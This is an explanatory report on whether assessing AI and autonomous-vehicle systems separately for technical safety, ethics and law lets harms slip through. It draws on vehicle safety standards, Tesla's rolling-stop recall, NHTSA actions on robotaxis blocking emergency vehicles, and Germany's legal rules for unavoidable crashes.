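# Does Separating Technical Safety from Ethical Acceptability Hide Important Failures?

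## How AI trustworthiness is divided into technical, ethical and legal parts

Trustworthy AI is a common name in policy and engineering for AI that people have good reason to rely on. Engineers assess whether a system is safe, ethicists whether it is acceptable and lawyers whether it is lawful, and they usually write up their answers in separate documents. A system can pass one assessment and fail another. For example, a driverless car may meet something it cannot interpret and stop in front of a fire engine to avoid a crash. An engineer who counts collisions will record a success, while somebody in a burning building waits longer for help. In July 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told developers of driverless cars to present solutions by the end of the month because their vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, as Popa reported in *NHTSA demands autonomous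 vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026). Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reported that they were also blocking fire trucks.

The division of labour may have let that problem through, or the cause may have been more ordinary, such as weak engineering or a hurry to launch. To tell which, we need to know where the division comes from, what each part covers and what it would mean for the division itself to hide a problem. In this report, a strand is any part of trustworthiness that is assessed separately.

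### The European guidelines of 2019

The best-known statement of the division is *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. The group said that AI should be lawful (respecting all applicable laws and regulations), ethical (respecting ethical principles and values) and robust, from a technical perspective "while taking into account its social environment".

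The group named a lawful component but mostly set it aside and gave guidance on the ethical and robust ones. It based its ethical principles on fundamental rights that existing law already largely reflects, and it wanted developers to go beyond formal compliance with the law. That is a sensible aim for ethics guidelines, but a developer can work through the whole document and still need someone else to say whether the system is legal.

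The group also drew up seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Safety is therefore listed separately from fairness and effects on society. The safety requirement covers accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. Stopping the car is a fallback plan, but the delayed fire engine fits more naturally under societal well-being, several entries later, which an engineer responsible for safety might never reach. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers can use to assess themselves.

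The three components do not require three separate teams, and the phrase about the social environment suggests keeping the work together. The narrower meanings developed through use. *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) compares what trustworthiness means from each side. In terms of robustness, it means engineering safe, secure and reliable systems, which is close to what computer scientists had long called dependable computing. In terms of ethics, it means building principled social arrangements around the technology. In the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, it means managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with penalties for providers who fail to comply. Urquhart and colleagues concluded that the legal notion draws on the ethical one but remains distinct from it. A system could therefore be trustworthy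 in one of these three senses and not in another.

### Separate teams, documents and sign-offs

Engineering frameworks often treat ethics and law as items on a longer list. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, proposed a development process that treats trustworthiness as a set of aspects each project may define for itself. Their own list includes functional safety, security, privacy, usability, reliability, and ethical and legal compliance. They acknowledged that these aspects can conflict and that developers must balance them. Their process then attaches a single "Trustworthiness Performance Level" to each requirement, reasoning that whoever builds a component needs to know how well it must perform more than which concerns determined the level. This is convenient, but programmers later in the process see the level without the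 trade-off that produced it.

Companies have approval procedures that match this division. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the procedure at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Staff sort safety issues into tiers and send those that need senior management to a Safety Board. Before Waymo changes the software, widens the conditions in which the cars operate or removes the trained human operator, it asks whether the result will be free of unreasonable risk. Vehicle safety standards define unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. The approval therefore includes a moral standard, which Waymo relied on "expert engineering and safety professional judgment" to apply.

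Researchers are divided in a similar way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it connected the two. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 papers counted as "critical bridging", in which writers look for shared problems while acknowledging their real disagreements. The 95.4% figure needs careful interpretation because a paper gets the lowest mark for engagement if it never mentions the other field, and a paper on bias in credit scoring may have no need to mention it.

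Co-authorship shows a similar pattern. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Their network excluded anyone with only one paper, and 51% of the remaining authors had work that matched keywords from both fields, so the fields overlap more than the 83.1% figure suggests. "AI safety" in these surveys also covers long-term risks from very capable systems, which are quite different from the risks examined in a car's hazard analysis. The two papers are good evidence that researchers in the two fields tend to work apart, but only indirect evidence about how a company signs off a product.

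People have practical reasons for dividing AI trustworthiness into technical, ethical and legal parts. The parts require different expertise. Somebody who can analyse how a braking system fails has usually not trained to judge a claim of discrimination, and Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, wants AI safety to build on the specialist methods that engineers developed in fields such as transport and health care. Separation also protects independence. An assessor responsible only for safety has less reason to trade it off against other aims, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that separate communities can pursue their own research without having it diluted by a forced synthesis. Engineers also want claims that they can test. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument: a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right and still leave engineers unsure what to change in a model's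 architecture or training, whereas a required stopping distance makes that clear.

### Safety, acceptability and acceptance

Technical safety means that engineers have assessed a system's risk of harm, as their assessment defines harm, and certified that it is low enough. They commonly set out their grounds in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", a definition that depends mainly on what counts as "harm" and what level of risk is "unacceptable".

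Safety engineers have traditionally used "harm" to mean physical damage, primarily to people's health and then to property, and have more recently added damage to psychological health and the environment. Whether discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy also count as safety harms is disputed. Habli does not much mind whether they are classed under safety or responsible AI, provided that assurance teams consider them systematically and include them in the safety work where they are causally relevant.

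An engineer can estimate a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity, although the inputs are often uncertain. That estimate is not enough to determine whether the risk is acceptable. Habli calls acceptability "a complex social notion not a technical one", since somebody has to decide who must find the risk acceptable and what else to take into account. A claim that a system is safe always includes that decision, even in a document that consists almost entirely of measurements.

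Ethical acceptability concerns whether anyone can morally justify imposing a system's risks and effects on people. A system may do well on technical safety but poorly on ethical acceptability. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, point to the tension between maximising safety over a whole group, such as all road users, and giving each individual an equal right to safety. If robotaxis cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 80 while deaths among wheelchair users rose from two to six, net risk, the total expected harm over all people and situations, would fall by a fifth. Wheelchair users might still object that deaths among them had tripled, and more crash data would make the figures more reliable without resolving that objection.

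Social acceptance describes whether a community accepts, or at least tolerates, a technology. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, separated it from ethical acceptability because he thought policymakers relied too heavily on acceptance. In his examples, which come from energy, people accept a technology but a moral problem remains. In Louisiana, a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without explaining that the plant would enrich uranium or giving them a quantitative estimate of the risk. It also consulted communities farther away but not the ones next to the proposed sites. In other cases, a compensation payment can become a bribe. A poor country might willingly take a rich country's nuclear waste because it has little bargaining power, but its consent would not make the arrangement fair.

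Taebi argued that public acceptance of a technology does not show that it is ethically acceptable. By the same distinction, public anger does not show that a technology is wrong, because people can reject something defensible. He wrote that opposition can "sometimes" come from ethical issues that decision makers overlooked, so he did not claim that it always does. He mentions wind parks, which some local communities opposed while the wider public endorsed the technology. The residents may be carrying an unfair share of the burden, or they may dislike the view. The protest would look much the same in either case, so counting protesters cannot show which explanation is right, particularly when the local and wider publics disagree.

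Anger still deserves attention. People exposed to a risk by others have a moral claim to know about it and to have some say in it, although Taebi concedes that a society that gave every affected person a veto could build very little. They may also know local conditions that an analyst doesn't, and their emotional reactions can point to moral issues that a risk estimate omits. Taebi proposes combining the public's evidence with the analyst's through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls that involves repeatedly adjusting considered judgements about particular cases, general principles and moral theory until they fit together. Taebi admits that they may never fit completely. After an accident, public outrage is a reason to look for a moral ground for complaint, such as a company concealing a risk or shifting it from its passengers to pedestrians who had no say,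 but that ground must be valid without the outrage.

### How separation can hide a failure

Separating the technical, ethical and legal assessments of an AI system hides a failure when each assessment can come out well or have no consequences, while the people who decide on release never have to deal with the harm. This can happen in three ways.

A harm may fall outside every team's remit, as the blocked fire engine would if the safety team counted only crashes that involve the car and the ethics team looked only at bias and privacy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the general pattern in research collaborations in which researchers divide the work cleanly ("you handle fairness, we handle alignment") and never ask how the parts interact. These researchers can then miss important issues because those issues lie where the two fields meet.

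A technical measure may contain a value choice that nobody notices, as when an engineer sets how confident a car must be that it sees a pedestrian before it brakes. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a vision system that might put the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, where it favours a road sign, though the two frames look identical to a human. The paper uses this example to show how hard it is to demonstrate that a learned function does what its designers meant, but the example also shows why the threshold matters. If the car brakes at 50%, it reacts to only the first frame. If it brakes at 20%, it reacts to both, but it also brakes for many road signs, which puts drivers close behind at some risk. A real system would combine many frames and several sensors, but somebody would still have to decide how much needless braking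 to accept to reduce the risk to pedestrians, and that decision would look like a parameter in the design file. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) discusses a wider range of such choices within safety justifications, including transferring risk from one group to another and trading a system's capability against its risk.

People working on one strand may also raise a warning that has no power to stop a release. For example, an ethics committee might report that a hospital's triage software ranks poorer patients lower, when only the chief engineer signs the release form. McDermid and colleagues distinguish a technical layer, a management layer and a governance layer of laws and policies. They place the critical decisions about a system with management and treat technical work mainly as information for those decisions. Under this division, a safety engineer's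 warning is also advice, unless a rule gives it more force.

Separating the assessments is to blame for a failure only if competent technical, ethical and legal assessments, each doing its own job, would still have missed the problem. If a car's brakes fail in the cold because nobody tested them in the cold, the fault is poor engineering, since testing brakes is the safety engineers' job. The separation is at fault if the engineers, ethicists and lawyers each checked everything in their remit, but the harm lay outside all the remits or could be found only by combining a fact from one team with a judgement from another.

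Cases where a reviewer gave a warning need slightly different treatment, because the reviewer did not miss the problem. An investigation has to establish what happened to the warning. If the release procedure did not require anyone to read the findings from one strand, the separation is partly to blame. If the person in charge read and understood the warning but launched anyway to beat a competitor, the cause was commercial pressure, and having the reviewers work alongside the engineers would have changed little.

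The test's weak point is the word "competent". It is fairer to judge assessors by the remit they had at the time, under the standard, law or company procedure they were following. Otherwise, after any accident, someone can claim that a truly competent engineer would have thought of the fire engine, and separation is never to blame. Hindsight can also make separation look more at fault than it was, because a joint team would have had only the knowledge available at the time. If that team would also have missed the problem, the cause was ignorance, and organising the reviewers differently would not have helped.

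## What vehicle safety standards include and leave out

Technical standards largely determine what a vehicle engineer is responsible for. Committees of experts write them so that companies in different countries share working methods and definitions, such as what "hazard" means. Most of the standards for automated driving come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and an important one comes from UL, an American safety organisation. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them binding. A company that has followed a standard can claim to have assessed safety properly, so its assessment can easily miss whatever the standard's definitions omit.

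### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means preventing harm when a vehicle's systems malfunction, as when a steering motor jerks the wheel. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out its definitions, each of which depends on the next:

- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.
- Risk is unreasonable if "valid societal moral concepts" make it unacceptable in the circumstances.
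- Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.
- Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from malfunctioning behaviour.
- Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or behaviour that departs from what the designers intended.

Engineers can work easily with most of these terms, because they can count injuries, grade them and estimate how often a part will fail. The second definition, however, makes every claim of safety depend on a moral judgement. ISO 26262 does not define a valid moral concept or give a method for finding one.

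Engineers use a rating system called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level. They rate each hazard for severity, for exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and for controllability (how easily a driver or someone else could still prevent the harm). The ratings determine how much the company must do about the hazard. The committee that drew up the scheme therefore made much of the moral judgement in advance. This is convenient for engineers, who can apply the scheme without asking what society thinks, but it also makes a value choice look like a technical one.

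Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, write that in practice companies assess hazards one at a time and deem the car safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks together or to consider dangers unrelated to a malfunction. Its approach assumes that a car will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Controllability is also awkward to rate when there is no driver to take control.

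### Tolerable risk in Guide 51

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is guidance for people who draft standards. It defines harm more broadly than ISO 26262 does, adding damage to property and the environment to injury and ill health. It also allows a standard to cover only harm to people, so the narrower definition in ISO 26262 is consistent with the guide.

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The ISO 26262 definition is similar, but the two can lead to different judgments about the same risk. Guide 51 refers to what society accepts, which is close to Taebi's social acceptance. ISO 26262 refers to moral concepts that are "valid", which could mean either morally sound or prevailing. Most drivers in the 1950s accepted cars without seat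 belts, so on a plain reading of Guide 51, that risk was tolerable at the time. An engineer who took "valid" to mean morally sound could have argued that the public was wrong, or did not know how many lives seat belts would save.

The guide is more helpful on who might get hurt. It recommends identifying the likely users, including vulnerable consumers and others the product affects, and then estimating the risk to the affected group. An assessor who did this would notice if a robotaxi endangered wheelchair users more than other people, even if total harm fell. ISO/IEC also asks drafting committees to decide whether to assess the risk themselves, for known hazards, or leave this to the manufacturer, for hazards the manufacturer identifies. A manufacturer given this job also has to interpret society's values.

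### ISO 21448 and designs that fall short

A car can injure someone while every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this problem, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality". It keeps the definitions of risk and safety from ISO 26262 but adds hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. Some insufficiencies are gaps in the specification, as when the designers never decided what the car should do if a police officer waves it through a red light. Others are performance limits, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against low sun. An insufficiency becomes dangerous when the car meets a triggering condition, in these cases the officer or the sun. Engineers look for such conditions, change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and repeat this until they can argue that the unknown dangerous scenarios are rare enough.

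Koopman and Widen doubt that a developer can always reach that point before launch, because the road may hold a great many hazards that are each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event and each occurs once in 100 million kilometres. A test fleet that drove 10 million kilometres would meet fewer than a tenth of them. After launch, the cars would still meet one of these events about every 10,000 kilometres. Koopman and Widen also observe that the standard rests on a general assumption that losses will come mainly from crashes, so a car standing still in the wrong place is not an obvious hazard to look for.

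ISO 21448 offers several rationales for deciding how much residual risk is acceptable, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). A developer may aim for a positive risk balance, meaning less harm than without the system, or may match comparable systems already in use. A developer may also reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning it cannot feasibly be reduced further at a reasonable cost.

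These rationales can give different answers for the same car. Suppose that human drivers injure ten people over some distance, an existing robotaxi service injures six and a new one would injure eight. The new service has a positive risk balance but is worse than the comparable system. If a cheap extra sensor would reduce the eight injuries to five, the risk is also not as low as reasonably practicable. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, add that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on what number would show that few enough unknown triggering conditions remain.

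### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 sets requirements for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. It counts more things as losses than ISO 26262 does, including damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. It strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole system, which addresses one of the complaints about ISO 26262. It also requires developers to keep monitoring the vehicles on the road, since a safety case may turn out to be wrong.

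Under UL 4600, a vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, and "acceptable" refers back to the overall risk determined in that same safety case. Koopman and Widen conclude that whoever writes the safety case has to define "safe." UL 4600 limits the writer's freedom by requiring a compelling, valid argument and listing many topics to consider. But a company could still argue rigorously for a risk level that other road users would never have agreed to.

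When UL (2020) announced the first edition, it stated that the standard did not define pass/fail criteria, cover acceptable risk levels, or set ethical rules for deciding when to release a product or for how the product behaves. UL 4600 therefore does not address whether a company should put the vehicle on the road or how the vehicle should treat people once it is there.

The announcement gives no reason for leaving out ethics. In it, Philip Koopman, who led the technical work on UL 4600 before he wrote the critique with Widen, said the standard prescribes no particular technology or tests because safety cases give companies the flexibility that a fast-changing technology needs. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports his comparison with infusion pumps, where a standard built around the safety case helps ensure that nobody overlooks a hazard on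 the list. The industry had not settled on a design, so a fixed test might have suited one company's sensors and not another's. This is a good reason not to prescribe sensors, but it doesn't explain why a company need not give an ethical justification for releasing the vehicle.

UL published the third and current edition in March 2023 (UL, 2023). It is less clear whether this edition keeps the exclusion in the same words. The opening clauses of the scope in *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023) neither repeat the exclusion nor add an ethical requirement, and they call the standard's requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. An undated UL overview does repeat the exclusion, but it also calls UL 4600 a "proposed Standard", so at least some of its wording is old. The evidence about acceptable risk is firmer, because Koopman and Widen (2024)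 still described the standard as leaving the meaning of "safe" to the company.

### ISO/TS 5083 and the choice of a criterion

The newest of these documents, ISO/TS 5083 (*Road vehicles*, 2025), is a technical specification for automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4 of a widely used industry scale. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must take over on request. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi that serves one city, needs no one to take over as long as it stays within set conditions.

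ISO's draft *Road vehicles* (2024) again defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and unreasonable risk still depends on valid societal moral concepts. The draft also defines a "risk acceptance criterion", which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. A criterion may be quantitative, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, or qualitative.

The published edition has a clause on defining these criteria. It sets out requirements and recommendations, followed by five "example solutions", including a quantitative risk balance. This approach is better than leaving the judgement inside a rating scheme, because a team that follows the clause has to discuss what it will accept. However, the solutions are only examples. ISO also placed the clause under the heading "Safety strategy", so the people making this ethical choice are likely to be safety engineers.

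### ISO 39003, a separate document for ethics

In July 2023, ISO published a separate document on ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), numbered ISO 39003. ISO's committee on road traffic safety management prepared this guidance, while a subcommittee of the road vehicles committee prepared ISO/TS 5083.

ISO 39003 ranks a list of values, with human dignity first and "security and safety" fifth. From these it derives eleven principles and then maxims, which are general rules of conduct. Developers put each maxim through eight checks inspired by Immanuel Kant. One check is whether the roads would become lawless if everyone followed the maxim. Another is whether a driver would still accept it after changing places with the person who bears the consequences. The maxims lead to "driving action policies", conditions that the software must satisfy before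 the car makes a manoeuvre. If a crash is unavoidable, the suggested policy is to compare the numbers of lives at risk and, if they do not clearly differ, to deal with whoever the car detected first.

The guidance also recommends an ethics assessment of the company, including whether anyone on the board champions ethics, whether the ethics specialists have suitable authority, and how much they supervise the people who write the software. It suggests checking the vehicle's ethical fitness alongside the other acceptance tests, before the public uses it, and considering whether the checkers can demand changes before release. A company that did all this would join its ethical and technical work quite closely, even though the guidance is in a separate document.

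ISO 39003 recommends an ethical assessment "where appropriate and desirable" but doesn't require one. It lets companies choose their own values and principles, and sets no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions. Developers can certify themselves, and the advice on writing up the results recommends an overall tone "of encouragement". ISO's technical standards are voluntary too, so the main difference is that ISO 39003 contains very little that a company could fail to meet. It may have been intended as a first step, since the stated objective was to lay out a framework for developing a later standard.

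ISO 39003 also applies only to level 5 vehicles, which would drive themselves everywhere without being limited to set conditions. ISO/TS 5083 applies to levels 3 and 4. The scopes of the ethics guidance and the newest technical specification therefore don't overlap, and a robotaxi confined to one city falls under only the technical specification. A developer could still choose to follow the ethics guidance.

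Having separate authors creates another problem. ISO 39003 excludes the technical method of controlling the car's decisions, so engineers who build that part had less reason to test the standard's rules against a working system. Two of those rules conflict in a way that a programmer who had to code both would quickly notice. Under one policy, the car should not delay a first responder, even if it must break traffic laws to get out of the way. But according to the maxim printed beneath it, acts that violate the law "should, therefore, not be allowed".

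### A car programmed to roll through stop signs

In October 2020 Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through stop signs. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), which despite its name required a driver to supervise. Tesla described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form that a manufacturer submits for a recall. The car could pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if seven conditions held:

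- the driver had enabled the feature
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to disable the feature. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths that the feature had caused during the fifteen months it was in use.

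An engineer using ISO 26262 would have examined what happened if a part failed and the car rolled when it should have stopped. But the designers intended the car to roll, so the rolling was not a malfunction and there was nothing to flag under the standard. The recall report gives the design as the cause of the defect.

ISO 21448 would have done better. Two of the seven conditions depend on the car detecting other road users, and a parked van could hide a cyclist. An engineer would treat the hidden cyclist as a triggering condition and estimate how often a collision would follow. The concern would be the collision, not the broken law. The feature could have passed if tests had shown that rolling cars hit no more people than stopping cars did. Under ISO 21448, the missing rule about stop signs would count as a gap in the specification only if it contributed to hazardous behaviour.

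UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 did not apply to a car with a supervising driver. If the same software had driven a robotaxi, UL 4600 would have required a safety case, and an assessor could have challenged its argument for rolling through stop signs, but the company would still have chosen the level of risk. Under ISO/TS 5083, the result would have depended largely on which acceptance criterion the developer chose. A limit on collisions would have missed the illegality, whereas a qualitative criterion such as "the car obeys traffic law" would have caught it. Guide 51 is for people who draft standards and would not have been used to assess the car. Uncomfortably, rolling stops still seem to fit its definition of tolerable risk, because many human drivers make them and their neighbours put up with it.

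ISO 39003 is the only document that clearly objects to the rolling stop itself. It recommends that a car respect all traffic laws "even in the middle of the night", when nobody is watching. It also criticises drivers who take advantage of others at four-way stops. But the guidance is for level 5 vehicles, which this car was not, and a company could have replaced that policy with its own.

The objection eventually came from outside, when Twitter users contacted NHTSA about the feature, according to The Drive, which also noted that most states require a full stop but federal law does not. NHTSA (2022) said the feature could increase the risk of a crash, so it treated an illegal manoeuvre as a safety defect without waiting for anyone to be hurt. This fits its past decisions, which Koopman and Widen note have not depended on a vehicle's net risk. They argue that even if a study showed that rolling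 stops prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall, people would probably still find the risk unreasonable because the company had automated a violation of the law. Incomplete stops were again among the faults in a wider recall of 362,758 Teslas in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

Separation may not have caused the rolling stop failure. The seven conditions show that somebody at Tesla had thought about collisions, and any lawyer who checked the traffic code would have found within minutes that the manoeuvre was illegal. Either nobody asked a lawyer or somebody decided to go ahead regardless, and the recall report does not record which. Still, the standards made the legal problem easier to overlook, because a team could have worked through ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 conscientiously without asking whether the manoeuvre was legal.

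### The case for narrow standards

Committees have good reasons for keeping standards narrow. An assessor must be able to tell whether a company has met a requirement, and a second assessor should reach the same answer. Assessors can agree on whether a car stops within 30 metres, but they might disagree about whether it treats pedestrians fairly. Committees also have no mandate to settle public values. The panel for UL 4600 included people from carmakers, robotics, aviation, insurers, government agencies, universities and a consumer advocacy organisation. They were well placed to say what belongs in a safety case, but few people would want them to decide how many extra pedestrian deaths a city should accept to reduce passenger deaths. Burton and McDermid assign that role to governments and authorities, which represent society's expectations about acceptable risk when they shape standards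 and regulations.

Governments have only partly spelled out the societal moral concepts that the standard refers to. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426. Like the standard, both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and both take human driving as the baseline. Neither explicitly allows for a broader idea of safety, and the EU regulation gives net accident statistics as its example.

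The defence of narrow scope is also weaker for some omissions than for others. Stopping at a stop sign is about as easy to test as any driving behaviour, and legislatures had already required it. A committee could require compliance with traffic law without settling any public values itself. It would need exceptions, such as allowing a car to cross a solid line to let an ambulance pass. Drafters can easily get these wrong, as ISO 39003 shows, but writing exceptions is ordinary work for a standards committee.

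Deciding how to distribute risk among different groups is much harder. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. They want new definitions of safety that include legal and ethical limits, partly because companies that care mainly about compliance will interpret the existing definitions in whatever way costs them least. A committee that thinks this goes beyond its mandate could still require a company to report pedestrian and passenger deaths separately and to name the person who judged the result acceptable, both of which an assessor could check in an afternoon.

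## Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

Germany has put into law some of the moral decisions that standards committees leave to others. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has included rules for a driverless car that cannot avoid a crash but can still affect who gets hurt. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van and the car is too close to stop. If it brakes in a straight line, it will probably hit the child. If it swerves, it may hit a cyclist in the next lane, or a wall, which would injure its passenger. A human driver would react on instinct, but an automated driving system follows software that engineers finished long before, so somebody could have decided in advance whom the car would endanger.

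Philosophers often compare this dilemma with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Germany, an ethics commission considered how the dilemma applies to cars, and the government and parliament then turned part of its advice into law. The ethicists finished their work before lawyers and engineers took it up, so the case is a good test of separating ethics from technical safety.

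### Surveys on whom a car should save

Many people approve of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they would rather not buy one. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents, recruited through Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one.

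The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, in some cases a family member, and to rate on a scale up to 100 how likely they were to buy each of two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for a car that would sacrifice them for the greater good. Respondents also disliked the obvious remedy, a government rule requiring every car to minimise deaths. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that the rule could cause more deaths than it prevented if it made people wait longer to switch to safer cars.

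These respondents did not represent the US population, and they were rating cars that nobody could yet buy. Each scenario also specified exactly who would die, which no car could predict with certainty. Still, the same people said what they approved of and what they would buy, so the gap between their answers suggests that a manufacturer has a commercial reason to favour its passengers and that its customers may not object.

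In the Moral Machine experiment (2018), Awad and colleagues used a website to ask visitors to choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. Respondents tended to save the larger group, the young, people who were obeying the law and people of high social status.

The website did not let visitors treat both sides equally. When Bigman and Gray offered that option in a study of fewer than 1,000 people, the share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. When the choice was between people of different ages, 61.1% chose equal treatment. Paulo and Kirchmair report in their 2025 book on regulating these dilemmas that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer, who reviewed the book, reads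 the study's supplementary data as showing the reverse. If he is right, even the preference for saving the larger group depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

Better surveys would still measure only social acceptance. Even if most people wanted a car to spare the young, it could still be wrong to build one that endangers a person because she is old.

### From the ethics commission to the Road Traffic Act

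The German transport ministry's ethics commission had rejected ranking people by age before the Moral Machine results came out. It published its report in 2017, with 20 rules that Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, call the first governmental ethical guidelines of their kind. Five of the commission's positions matter most for unavoidable crashes:

- Protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property.
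- Software must not choose between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, although general programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who do not.
- True dilemmas, such as one life against another, depend so much on the situation that nobody can standardise them or program an answer that is beyond ethical dispute.

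The third position is hard to apply, because a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes hurt one person instead of two. The commission seems to have meant to distinguish a general policy, which lowers everyone's risk before anybody knows who will be in danger, from a decision to kill a particular person to save others. Many philosophers would accept that distinction, but the same line of code could fit either description.

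In March 2021 the government sent parliament a bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, which became law that year. Section 1e requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must be able to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, such as a person's life or somebody's property, the system must consider how important each interest is and give human life the highest priority. If the car will endanger human life whatever it does, the system must apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics", in the unofficial translation that Hölzer uses.

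The government explained these conditions in notes to the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It credited the ethics commission and also relied on the German constitution, which protects human dignity and the right to life. It agreed that lawmakers could not settle individual dilemmas in advance, because any list of cases would have gaps, and concluded that the law should instead set a general framework for the parameters that engineers program.

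Section 1e also covers traffic law, which the technical standards had made easy to overlook in the case of Tesla's rolling stops. A driverless car must obey the rules of the road by itself. If it can continue only by breaking one, it must enter a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre to a person outside the car, who decides whether to allow it. The notes give the example of a traffic light stuck on red. Obeying traffic law is therefore part of the car's technical specification.

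The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), an ordinance on approving and operating these cars, added more detail. To avoid collisions, a car must detect other road users, bystanders, animals and objects, and predict how they will move. It must then weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected and carry out a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. The car must assume that moving vehicles can slow by at most ten metres per second squared. The ordinance is much less exact about how to weigh the risks, and refers back to section 1e for that.

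### What an engineer can build from section 1e

An engineer can implement parts of section 1e directly. The software that chooses the car's path can leave out age and sex, and rank a person above a dog and a dog above a parked car. A tester can check both by running the same crash in simulation with a different person in the road.

Other choices are much less clear. Suppose a car can either scrape a parked van, certainly causing €5,000 of damage, or pass a pedestrian, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing her. If the priority for human life covers any risk at all, the car must scrape the van. If it covers only serious risks, somebody has to choose a numerical threshold for engineers to use, because Section 1e does not supply one.

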